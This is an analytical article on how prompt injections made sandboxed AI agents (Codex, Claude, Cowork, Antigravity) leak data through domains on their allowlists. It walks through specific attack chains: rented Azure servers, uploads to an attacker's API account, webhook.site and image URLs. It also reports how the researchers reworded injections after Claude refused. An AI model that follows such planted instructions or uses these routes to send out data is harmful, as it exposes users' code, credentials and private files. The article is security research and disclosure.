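# Data exfiltration through allowlisted domains in sandboxed coding agents

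## Why coding agents were given domain allowlists (to June 2025)

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could receive data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents despite the lists of approved internet domains that the companies supplied to limit where the agents could send it. OpenAI's list for Codex, its programming agent, included a domain on which anyone can rent a server, as Rehberger described in *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Anthropic's default list allowed uploads to an attacker's own account.

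A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, runs commands and changes files to complete a programming task. Vendors often run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. A domain allowlist restricts egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, to the domains on the list. Its main purpose is to prevent data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to a place an attacker can read.

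### What a coding agent wants from the network

On 16 May 2025, OpenAI launched Codex, a coding agent that runs on OpenAI's cloud servers. (OpenAI also uses the name for a tool that runs on a developer's own computer.) The user connects a repository (a project's code and its history) from the code-hosting site GitHub and types a request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task typically takes between 1 and 30 minutes. The agent works in an environment that holds a copy of the code, where it edits files, runs the project's tests and tries again when they fail. The user then reviews the changes and can open a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the project.

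Much of this work requires internet access. Most software depends on packages, which are code that other people have published on public registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and a project will not run until its packages are downloaded. Projects also use code from other repositories, and programmers look up unfamiliar errors in online documentation. When OpenAI gave Codex internet access, it said the agent could now install and upgrade packages and run tests that need outside resources, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*.

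The first version of Codex gave the model no internet access. A user-configured setup script installed packages while the sandbox was online, and OpenAI then cut the connection before handing control to the model. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*, Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI argued that an offline environment with human review let the company give the model "a lot more freedom safely". The usual alternative is to have a person approve each risky action. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns that developers who face constant approval requests start to approve them without reading them. A network limit works without supervision, so it suits an agent that runs alone for half an hour.

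### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI was worried about prompt injection, which its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the Codex launch, lists as one of four product-specific risks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a document or a GitHub issue (a bug report or request), and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the user's account or conversation. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and that the site's formatting can hide text from a project's maintainer that the maintainer's agent still reads. According to NVIDIA's team, attackers can also hide instructions in pull requests, a repository's recorded history and the instruction files that projects keep for their agents.

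Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) why the attack works. The model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and it cannot reliably distinguish which tokens carry authority.

In the same essay, dated 16 June 2025, Willison wrote that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argued that an attacker can easily trick any agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it off. If the agent can't communicate with the outside, for instance, an injection may still do damage inside the sandbox, but the attacker receives nothing.

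A coding agent can hardly avoid private data or untrusted content, because it works on the user's code, which is often private, and routinely reads bug reports and package notes written by strangers. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, thought it unrealistic to keep untrusted instructions out altogether, given how people like to use these tools. His June essay lists fourteen earlier data leaks of this kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

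OpenAI also trained codex-1, the model behind Codex, to ignore injected instructions, and reported that it ignored 98% of the injections in a purpose-built test suite. The examples OpenAI gives are attempts to make the model abandon its task or do something specific later, such as print "HACKED!" as its final answer, and neither kind involves stealing data. An attacker can also reword an injection and retry. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Maloyan and colleagues found attacks succeeded 50–80% of the time against production coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The agents and attacks were different, so these figures are not directly comparable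 with OpenAI's, but neither result supports relying on the model alone. OpenAI also used a network sandbox, which it described as "a critical layer of defense" for cases where an injection gets through.

An allowlist is meant to keep most of that layer while letting the agent download packages. When a command in the sandbox requests a web address, the request first goes to an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The proxy compares the requested domain with the allowlist and drops the request if no entry matches. If the agent tries to send source code to an attacker's server whose domain is not on the list, the connection never opens, even if an injection has fooled the model.

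PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security firm, makes the argument more cautiously, saying that exfiltration is "likely to fail" if the agent cannot route traffic to a domain that the attacker controls. An allowlist proxy cannot confirm that this condition holds by checking a domain's name, because the name alone does not show who can read the data sent there.

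### Codex's network settings in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 OpenAI let users give Codex internet access while it worked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that access was off by default and that there were "complex tradeoffs" (Willison, *Codex agent internet access*, 3 June 2025).

OpenAI's *Codex*, the product's collected documentation in a copy from March 2026, describes the two phases of a cloud task. In the first, Codex creates an isolated container, copies in the repository, runs the setup script with full internet access, and then applies the user's network settings. In the second, the agent runs commands in a loop until it presents an answer and a record of the files it changed. This order is a protection because the model is not in control while the setup script has full internet access.

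For the agent phase, users chose among the following settings, which OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes. They made the choice separately for each environment.

| Setting | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Off (the default) | Nothing on the internet |
| On, with the preset "None" | Only the domains that the user enters |
| On, with "Common dependencies" | OpenAI's preset list, plus any domains the user adds |
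| On, with "All (unrestricted)" | Every domain |

The Common dependencies preset saved users from having to work out which domains to allow. OpenAI acknowledged that finding the right ones could take "some trial and error", because a single installation may use several servers whose names the user has never seen. The list had 71 entries, including package registries, code hosts such as github.com and gitlab.com, the sites of Linux distributions, and some very large corporate domains such as google.com and microsoft.com. OpenAI promised to keep it up to date in response to feedback.

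Users could also restrict the agent's web requests by method, which indicates what a request is for. GET requests a page or file, HEAD requests a description of it, and OPTIONS checks which methods a server accepts, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE mostly send or change data. Codex could limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, so that downloads still worked but ordinary uploads failed. Willison thought the advice to use this limit was wise. It reduces the risk of exfiltration but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent can write data into the address of a GET request, and whoever runs the server can read that address in the logs. PromptArmor describes a version of this on a reputable domain, in which a pre-filled link to a Google form lets an attacker collect data through a GET request.

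The sandbox also held data worth stealing. It had to contain the repository, and it could also contain stored values, which Codex divides into two kinds. OpenAI encrypts "secrets" with an extra layer, makes them available only to setup scripts and removes them before the agent phase starts. "Environment variables", named values that programs look up as they run, stay in place for the whole task. A setup script can therefore use a password to download a private package without exposing it to the agent, but the agent can reach any key that the program needs while it runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose code calls several AI services ran into this problem. The code needed the keys to run, and the straightforward place to put them was in environment variables, where the agent could read them. Another user recommended that the developer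 run tests that needed the keys outside Codex. The developer was a little disappointed, and wondered about creating keys for Codex alone and discarding them afterwards.

### OpenAI's own example of a leak

OpenAI published a worked example of the attack alongside the new setting. In the example, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that looks like a bug report. The writer of the issue describes a short script that supposedly produces an error, and asks for someone to run it and provide the output. When Codex fetches the issue and runs the script, the script sends the latest commit (the most recent recorded change to the code) to an outside web server. The example has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and OpenAI published it about two weeks before his essay popularised the phrase.

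OpenAI knew the general risk and told its customers about it. It advised them to use Codex only with trusted resources, to allow only the domains and HTTP methods they needed, and to review the agent's output and work log. Review helps less than the other two measures because it can reveal a leak only after it has happened.

Either OpenAI's preset list or its method limit would have blocked the example, because the destination is not on the Common dependencies list and the script uses POST. A user could reasonably have concluded from the page that choosing Common dependencies dealt with the problem. On launch day, Willison called OpenAI's approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains might offer an unexpected way to get data out.

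### How one entry can approve many servers

The owner of a domain such as example.com can create subdomains, such as docs.example.com, point each at a different machine, and let other people use them. An allowlist therefore needs a rule for what an entry covers. Under an exact rule, the entry example.com approves only that host, while under a broader rule it also approves every subdomain, whoever runs it.

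Products differ on whether an allowlist entry also covers subdomains. According to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), GitHub's agent had a similar design to Codex in mid-2025, with limited internet access by default and a recommended allowlist that users could extend or switch off. In that document, an entry also covers subdomains, so packages.contoso.corp, for example, admits prod.packages.contoso.corp but not artifacts.contoso.corp. For the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer, OpenAI has since documented that a plain host name matches only itself, and that users must add a wildcard (an asterisk that stands for any name) to include subdomains, according to a June 2026 copy of its *Agent approvals & security*.

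OpenAI published the cloud agent's preset domains without stating whether an entry also covered its subdomains, and users could not work this out from the list. It contains microsoft.com and, separately, packages.microsoft.com and mcr.microsoft.com, which would be redundant if the first entry covered the other two.

The risk of the broad rule depends on who can get a subdomain. Approving every subdomain of example.com adds little risk if only one company's staff can create them. But if example.com belongs to a cloud provider that gives each customer a subdomain, a single entry approves every customer, including any attacker who opens an account. A domain where unrelated customers can run servers or store content is a shared domain. PromptArmor advises users who need one particular server on a shared domain to approve its exact name.

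Listing exact host names does not solve the problem on sites such as GitHub and npm, where strangers publish under the same host name. An injected instruction could make the agent publish private data there for the attacker to collect. Codex's list included both sites and azure.com, the Microsoft cloud domain that Rehberger tested within a week of the launch.

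## The Codex demonstration and OpenAI's response (June to August 2025)

### Finding azure.com on the list

Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that he looked through the 71 domains for any where an attacker could read server logs or run software. Access to the logs would be enough to collect stolen data. Running software would be worse, because the attacker could then set up a command-and-control server, which sends commands to a compromised machine and receives the results.

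Rehberger immediately noticed the entry for azure.com. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rents virtual machines (simulated computers in a data centre) to customers. A customer can name a machine in Azure's control panel, and the machine's full address then ends in cloudapp.azure.com. Rehberger could therefore put his own server under a domain that OpenAI had approved.

OpenAI had not stated whether an entry covered its subdomains, but Rehberger expected Codex to allow any hostname ending in azure.com. Codex connected to his machine, whose hostname was several levels below azure.com. If Codex treated the other 70 entries the same way, the preset allowed connections to far more servers than the 71 domains it listed.

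### The attack, step by step

Rehberger first rented the Azure machine and installed Sliver, a remote-control tool that security testers use. He also prepared an implant, a small program that connects back to the server and waits for commands. The only defence at this stage was OpenAI's choice of allowed domains. Microsoft had no obvious reason to refuse a customer who wanted an ordinary virtual machine, and the allowlist did not distinguish between Azure customers.

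He then planted the injection in a GitHub issue, which he wrote as a report of errors in loading external resources. It included a request to run a "connectivity debugger" and send back the error message. OpenAI had published an example of a leak in nearly the same form a week before. To defend against this, OpenAI advised users to point Codex only at trusted resources. On a public project, where strangers can open issues, a maintainer following that advice would have to vet each issue before handing it to the agent. A careful maintainer might have noticed that this one involved running an unknown program from someone else's repository, but people use coding agents partly to avoid reading every bug report closely.

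The user then asked Codex to investigate the issue. Codex had launched a few weeks earlier on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model adapted for software engineering, according to OpenAI's 2025 system card addendum. The defence at this point was the model's training against injections, and it failed, possibly because the request fitted the task. Running a diagnostic tool is a normal part of investigating a connection error, whereas the injections in OpenAI's published test examples were meant to divert the model from its work. OpenAI had also trained Codex to refuse requests to develop malicious software, as TechRepublic reported, but the instructions in the issue were to run an existing program.

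Codex downloaded the program, marked it as executable and ran it. The file came from githubusercontent.com, a domain that GitHub uses to serve files and that has its own entry on the Common dependencies list. The preset therefore allowed access to both the domain that hosted the malware and the one the malware reported to. GitHub is much harder to remove from such a list than azure.com, because programmers routinely fetch other people's code from it. OpenAI's optional limit on request methods would not have stopped the download, which required only a GET request. No one had to approve the command, because Codex's cloud tasks run unattended.

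The implant then contacted Rehberger's server, and the allowlist let the connection through because the address ended in azure.com. Codex connected several times in a short period and kept trying to reconnect. Rehberger does not discuss whether the HTTP method limit would have interfered with this traffic. It might have disrupted an implant that sends its results by POST, but an attacker who runs the server can use GET requests instead, with stolen data in the URLs and new commands in the responses.

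Once the implant was running, the attacker no longer needed the model. An injection alone must specify in advance what the agent should look for, and it works only if the model follows every step. With an implant, a person can explore the machine and decide what to take. OpenAI advised users to review the agent's work log, but the log records the agent's own actions and may not include commands sent through an implant. Rehberger suggested that companies consider installing monitoring software on the machines where agents run, as many already do on employees' computers.

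Finally, Rehberger used the connection to view the machine's settings and environment variables. Values stored as "secrets" were already gone, but the connection exposed the source code and any key kept in an environment variable.

The container itself was not breached, and Rehberger did not claim otherwise. An attacker in his position would have reached only what the user had put inside it, which is an advantage of running the agent in the cloud. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates the version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer as inherently riskier, because its desktop app can read any file there even in the most restrictive mode.

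The user's remaining safeguard was to review Codex's final message, but by then the attacker already had control. In the demonstration, that message opened with "Heyo, I'm Copirate" because Codex had picked up a joke instruction file that Rehberger had written for GitHub Copilot and forgotten about. In one run, Codex had therefore twice followed instructions the user had not meant it to follow, though Rehberger mentions the joke file as an amusing side effect.

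### How much the demonstration proves

Rehberger showed that an attacker who could get Codex to read their text could take remote control of its machine if the user had turned on internet access with the Common dependencies preset. He did not report how many attempts it took or how often the attack worked, and he tested only one product, with the model it used in mid-2025. His result therefore does not show how often a newer model would run the program.

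The missing success rate matters more for judging the model than for judging the allowlist. The network sandbox was meant to contain injections that get past the model. In this case one did, and the allowlist let the attacker's traffic out. A model that resists more injections makes such cases rarer without changing where the traffic can go.

The demonstration also gives a rough idea of how much work the allowlist added for an attacker. Rehberger published it on 2 August 2025 as part of his "Month of AI Bugs", a series of daily reports on security flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered ten products, according to Willison. Some had no comparable network limit. Google's coding agent Jules had unrestricted internet access, and an agent called OpenHands downloaded and launched malware from Rehberger's own website. Against Codex with the preset on, he had to find a suitable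 entry on the allowlist and rent a machine from a particular company. This would defeat an attacker who had not looked at the list, but the list was public and Rehberger spotted the entry at once.

PromptArmor adds that a shared preset helps attackers plan. Users who write their own lists will approve different domains, and an attacker may not know which ones. With the Common dependencies preset, an attacker can prepare a single server and expect every environment that uses the preset to be able to reach it.

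### "Not Applicable"

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, a week after Codex gained internet access. OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable". Rehberger's account gives no reason, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considered the attack a risk it had already documented, a failing of the model rather than a security flaw, or something else. He waited 53 days before publishing.

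In OpenAI's defense, it left internet access off by default and let users enter their own domains. Willison's launch-day screenshot of the settings screen shows a warning about prompt injection and exfiltration on the same form as the allowlist menu. OpenAI described the preset as a collection of domains that developers commonly need, and did not promise that each was safe from attackers. Rehberger himself called the warning "pretty clear" and the custom allowlist a great addition that other vendors should offer.

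People reasonably take a vendor's preset as a recommendation. Someone who chooses Common dependencies over unrestricted access is trying to be careful, and is unlikely to know how Azure names its customers' machines. OpenAI's page advised users to allow only the domains they needed, but then offered 71 at once, covering so many programming languages that hardly any project would need them all. OpenAI had invited feedback on the list, but Rehberger noted at publication that the company had not acted on a report that one entry allowed access to anyone's server.

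The second argument is stronger, at least for azure.com. OpenAI could not have fixed prompt injection in response to one report, and a general warning is a reasonable answer to a problem with no known fix. Changing an allowlist entry is much easier. Some customers may need packages that Microsoft hosts under azure.com, but OpenAI could have replaced the entry with the exact names of those servers. Willison observed that the flaws vendors left open that month were mostly ones they could not fix without making the product much less useful, but that explanation does not fit the azure.com entry well.

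Rehberger concluded that the burden seemed to fall on users and developers, and he advised them to allow only the exact domains they wanted Codex to reach. In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* (2026), he criticised vendors for trusting the output of language models or shifting responsibility to users, which he called a "Normalization of Deviance". The essay also describes how he showed that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, hand over a user's private email address. OpenAI did fix that problem within weeks, although he could not tell how.

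### The approved addresses in ChatGPT

A day before the Codex post, Rehberger had opened the series with a post about a similar gap in ChatGPT. ChatGPT displays an image by requesting it from its web address, so an injected instruction can leak private text by having ChatGPT put that text in the address. Rehberger had reported this kind of leak in April 2023, according to his timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. That December, OpenAI introduced a partial fix called url_safe, a check meant to stop ChatGPT from loading images from untrusted addresses. At first it protected only the web version.

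The check accepted windows.net, another Microsoft domain. Customers can open an Azure storage account at an address ending in blob.core.windows.net and read a log of every request it receives. Rehberger's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how a malicious document could use such an account to collect a user's recent conversation history. The attack required loading only one image. It used no malware, and the attacker did not need to run any software on the approved domain.

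Rehberger had reported the bypass in October 2024. He asked OpenAI for an update several times in the month before publication and received none, so he published without the text of the injection. His recommendations included making OpenAI's list of safe domains public. Codex's list, by contrast, was public, so anyone could check it for mistakes.

He named apache.org, one of the 71 entries on the Codex list, as a second domain that passed the check and whose server logs he could inspect. He did not explain how he read the logs, and he did not try the method against Codex. This is therefore not a second demonstration, but it supports his warning that the preset probably contained other exfiltration routes.

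In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that ChatGPT treated bing.com as safe, and that attackers could hide malicious addresses behind Bing's advertising links, which forward visitors to other sites. This bypass did not require attackers to rent anything on the approved domain.

### The list after August 2025

In a copy of OpenAI's page stored on 9 May 2026, eleven months after the report, the Common dependencies list still had 71 entries, including azure.com. The page also still included OpenAI's promise to update the list in response to feedback. (Willison's summary of the series gives the domain as azure.net, but Rehberger's post and OpenAI's page both have azure.com.)

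PromptArmor reviewed the settings in the same month. It rated Common dependencies a high risk, a list the user writes a medium risk, and unrestricted access a critical risk. It also wrote that Rehberger's attack "remains viable today", but did not describe a new test alongside that statement. OpenAI could have blocked rentable machines under azure.com without showing this in its published list, but PromptArmor's assessment suggests it had not.

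OpenAI then rebuilt the product. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), posted on OpenAI's developer forum on 30 September 2026, announced the new version, which lets users prepare an environment once and reuse it for many tasks. On 6 October, Tailscale, whose private-networking software works with the new version, wrote that OpenAI was still rolling it out to paying customers.

The new version has different network options. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a setup guide based on OpenAI's documentation, describes a preset called "Package managers" and a setting called "Custom domains only". The name "Package managers" suggests a narrower list than Common dependencies, which also included general corporate sites. But the guide does not list the preset's domains, so it remains unclear whether azure.com is one of them.

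Another change, which affects the last step of Rehberger's attack, now lets users store a credential as a "network secret". Programs in the sandbox receive only a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the real value when a request goes to a destination allowed for that secret. An attacker who took over the machine and listed its variables would find the placeholder instead of the key. Ordinary environment variables still go directly to the programs, so an attacker can read them.

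## The same weakness in other products (October 2025 to spring 2026)

Between October 2025 and January 2026, researchers found three more products, two from Anthropic and one from Google, whose default allowlists included a domain where an attacker could collect data. A fourth case, in Codex's desktop app in April 2026, was similar but probably didn't involve an allowlist.

### Claude's code interpreter

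Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, has a code interpreter, a sandbox where it runs programs to analyse data or produce documents. By October 2025 the sandbox could make network requests. The default setting, "package managers only", allowed access to services such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the list of domains this setting allowed was short, and its first entry was api.anthropic.com.

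That domain serves Anthropic's API rather than a package manager. Customers' own programs use Claude through the API. All customers send their requests to the same address, and a key in each request identifies the account. Rehberger first considered making a hijacked Claude send messages to his own account. He then found that the Files API, which customers use to upload documents for Claude to work on, could carry entire files. If a program in the victim's sandbox uploads a file with the attacker's key, the file goes to the attacker's account.

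In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document from an attacker. Claude followed instructions in the document and used a new feature for searching past chats to find the user's latest conversation. It saved the text in the sandbox, then ran a short program that uploaded the file with Rehberger's key. The conversation appeared in the file list of his own account. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, roughly ten thousand pages of plain text, and an attacker could upload several files.

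The stolen conversation entered the sandbox only when Claude fetched it. In the Codex attack through azure.com, Rehberger could reach only what the user had put in the container. In the Claude attack, the attacker could also take whatever Claude could read through its other features, which for some users includes email and company documents.

Claude often refused to cooperate. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but he had not recorded it and could not repeat it for a long time. Claude treated the key written out in the instructions as suspicious, and several disguises failed before he found a version that worked. The model's training therefore made the attack harder, but he needed only an Anthropic account to get past the allowlist.

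Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of security flaws for companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. He argued that the default network setting was itself a security vulnerability. On 30 October Anthropic told him that reports of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed his. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that Anthropic changed its position after he published.

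Anthropic's first answer has some logic, because nothing would have leaked if Claude had ignored the document. But the network limit was meant for cases where the model fails.

Anthropic had also warned users that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger worried that people would assume "package managers only" was secure. That assumption seems likely, given the name. He suggested that Anthropic allow the sandbox to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

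The setting affected many people. In a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, network access is on by default for the free plan and both individual paid plans. For Team plans, the page lists the default as off in one place and on in another. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with access off, which it says eliminates the risk of data leaving the sandbox. It also says Claude's connections to outside tools keep working regardless of the network setting, so an organisation has to assess those separately.

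### Google Antigravity

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor with an agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. The agent can open web pages in a browser, partly to check the application it is building. This browser had its own allowlist, and Google's default version included webhook.site. Anyone can create an address on that site and read every request sent to that address.

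PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on a user who wanted to connect an application to Oracle's business software and gave Gemini a guide found online. The guide contained instructions, halfway down in 1-point type, to collect code and credentials for a supposed visualisation tool. Gemini gathered some code and tried to open the file holding the user's Amazon cloud keys. Antigravity's default settings blocked its file-reading tool from that file, so Gemini printed the contents with a terminal command. It then added the code and keys to a webhook.site URL and had a browser agent open the URL.

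PromptArmor used the settings that Google recommends during installation, which let Gemini decide when to ask for human review. A user watching the agent could have stopped it, but one of Antigravity's main selling points is a screen for managing several agents at once, most of them in the background.

PromptArmor did not report the problem privately before publishing, because Google already warned new users about data exfiltration. That reason is debatable, since nobody could learn from a general warning that webhook.site is on the allowlist, and Google could have removed the entry quickly. But a private report might have achieved nothing. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, relays another researcher's statement that Google had called a different leak in Antigravity intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters also listed exfiltration through the browser agent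 as a known issue that it was working to fix and would not pay rewards for.

Removing webhook.site from the allowlist would have blocked only one exfiltration route. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red the same day as Willison's note, Rehberger sent out the contents of a credentials file in two other ways, through a tool that fetches web pages and through an image in the agent's reply. Both flaws came from Windsurf, an older editor whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion, and he had reported them to Windsurf that May. PromptArmor had also found three leaks that did not need the browser. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) described another attack chain that ended in an image.

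Antigravity's list restricted only one tool, so it was much weaker protection than an egress proxy, regardless of its entries. Willison advised assuming that theft is possible and limiting the damage by giving coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits.

### Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for office work. A user gives it access to a folder, and it reads, edits and creates files there. It completes tasks by writing and running code, though it is not a coding agent in the usual sense. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Cowork was built on "the very same foundations" as its coding agent Claude Code. The code Cowork wrote ran in a virtual machine that could contact few domains, including api.anthropic.com.

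Two days after the launch, PromptArmor showed that Rehberger's route still worked. (Some press coverage placed the October flaw in Claude Code, but he had found it in the chat product.) In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded what looked like a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches Claude a particular task and that users share online. This one was a Word document with an injection in tiny white text on a white background. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Cowork uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's account without ever asking for approval. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

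PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second scenario, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker by the same route. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's most capable model at the time. PromptArmor acknowledged that Opus 4.5 resists injections better than Haiku but did not say how many attempts either attack took. Using the stronger model did not prevent exfiltration, though it may well have made an attack harder.

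Anthropic had told Cowork users to avoid sharing sensitive files and to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor noted that the company was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, and quoted Willison's objection that this advice was unfair to people who don't program. Even programmers would have found it hard to follow, because to spot this theft a user had to expand a collapsed panel, read the command inside it and realise that the key in a request to Anthropic's own service belonged to somebody else.

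Anthropic already knew about the route, having accepted the October report as valid eleven weeks earlier. Haste therefore doesn't explain much, though The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had built Cowork in about a week and a half and asked whether security had received enough attention. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that, after PromptArmor published, Anthropic confirmed plans to update Cowork's virtual machine and change how it interacts with the API. Anthropic could not delete the API's allowlist entry because Cowork cannot work without the API, and it eventually blocked requests that carried an outsider's key, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*.

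### The Codex desktop app

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI extended Codex beyond programming, as announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). The desktop app could now operate the user's computer and work with more of their everyday tools, including email. Five days later, PromptArmor reported a leak to OpenAI.

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an attack in which a user asks Codex to sort through their inbox, and one of the emails contains a prompt injection. Codex writes a reply that includes an image. The image's address is a pre-filled link to the attacker's Google form, with the text of the user's other emails as answers. When the app tries to display the image, it submits the form. The user does nothing after the first request and never sees the malicious email. PromptArmor obtained legal correspondence, financial plans and security notifications this way.

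A Google form is a natural choice for getting past a domain list, and PromptArmor had used one this way a few months earlier. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on an email product that restricted where images could come from but had approved Google Docs, which also hosts forms. But PromptArmor mentions no such list for Codex.

OpenAI's description of a very similar flaw suggests that the app did not limit which domains it loaded images from. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI wrote that the Codex app for macOS fetched remote images automatically, so an injection could send data to "an attacker-controlled server". If any server would work, the attacker did not need Google. The entry credits two other reporters and not PromptArmor, so it may not cover exactly the same bug. Still, it is most likely that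 PromptArmor reused a technique that had worked elsewhere and that the app would have loaded an image from almost anywhere.

The case therefore provides little evidence about allowlists, but it shows a limit of network sandboxes. The app fetched the image while displaying the reply, so a rule covering only the commands Codex runs would not have applied.

OpenAI acted on this report, whereas it had closed the one about azure.com on the day it arrived. HackerOne asked PromptArmor for more details on 6 May and confirmed the flaw on 14 May, and by 21 May PromptArmor had reported that OpenAI had fixed it. In the catalogue entry, published in July, OpenAI says it fixed the flaw by turning off all remote images in replies, which removes the need for a list of trusted sites.

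The difference may have more to do with how much each fix would disrupt users than with a change of attitude. Few people need an agent's replies to load pictures from strangers' websites, while some Codex users may well have needed something under azure.com. OpenAI had not always acted quickly on leaks through images. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the leak he reported in ChatGPT in 2023, whereas Microsoft blocked such images in Bing Chat that May.

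### Three ways to receive the data

In the cases that did involve a list, attackers had three ways to receive data at an approved destination.

| Where the data goes | Example | What the attacker needs | What would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server on a shared domain | azure.com in Codex | A rented machine | Approving exact host names only |
| The attacker's account on an approved service | api.anthropic.com in Claude and Cowork | An account and its key | Checking whose account each request uses |
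| A public service that records what it receives | webhook.site in Antigravity | A free address on the service | Removing the service from the list |

Allowlisting exact host names blocks a server rented by the attacker, which is otherwise the most dangerous of the three because the attacker can also use it to send commands. It doesn't block uploads to an attacker's account on an allowed service. To stop those, the proxy has to inspect the request and decide whether the key belongs to the user. Anthropic can do that for its own API because it knows which user it started the sandbox for. This is harder for other companies' services, because the vendor may not know which accounts a user owns. PromptArmor warns that any service that accepts uploads from account holders becomes an exfiltration channel if the attacker can supply the login details. Codex's limit on request methods would block such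 uploads, but it would also stop the agent from publishing anything for the user.

Limiting request methods does not help against a service that records requests, because the data travels in the URL. A URL holds less than a 30 MB file, but in the Superhuman test, PromptArmor still extracted the full text of several emails with a single reply. In another test, it extracted parts of more than 40 emails. Few users would miss webhook.site if Google removed it from a default list. Google Docs is harder to block, because many companies keep their documents on the same domain that serves strangers' forms.

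### Thefts outside tests

These demonstrations show that each route was open, with particular settings, on the day of the test. Like the Codex demonstration, they don't include success rates, and both Rehberger and PromptArmor could rewrite an injection until it worked. They also chose which products to examine, and a researcher who finds nothing wrong with an allowlist is unlikely to write about it. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publicise flaws like these, because it sells a service that monitors AI products for them. This is no reason to doubt the findings, since Anthropic accepted that the Files API problem was real and OpenAI fixed the leak in its app.

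None of the published accounts describes a real theft by any of these routes. OpenAI stated in the catalogue entry for the Codex app that it knew of no exploitation outside tests, but this covers only the image flaw.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. Anthropic acknowledges that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the only record is a successful, authorised request in the log. A user might eventually notice a strange bill if their cloud keys went to webhook.site, but would probably never find out that their loan estimate had gone to another Anthropic account.

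## How sandbox designs changed in 2026 and what network isolation can do

### From destination filter to capability grant

On 25 May 2026 Anthropic published an engineering account of how it isolates its products, including what it learned from the Files API attack on Cowork. It now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same functions. When Anthropic approved api.anthropic.com, it also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

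Approving a domain takes more than trusting its owner. Anthropic had good reason to trust its own domain, but allowing it still left a way to exfiltrate data. Whoever writes the allowlist has to know what a stranger with an account can do on each domain, and that may change when the owner adds a feature.

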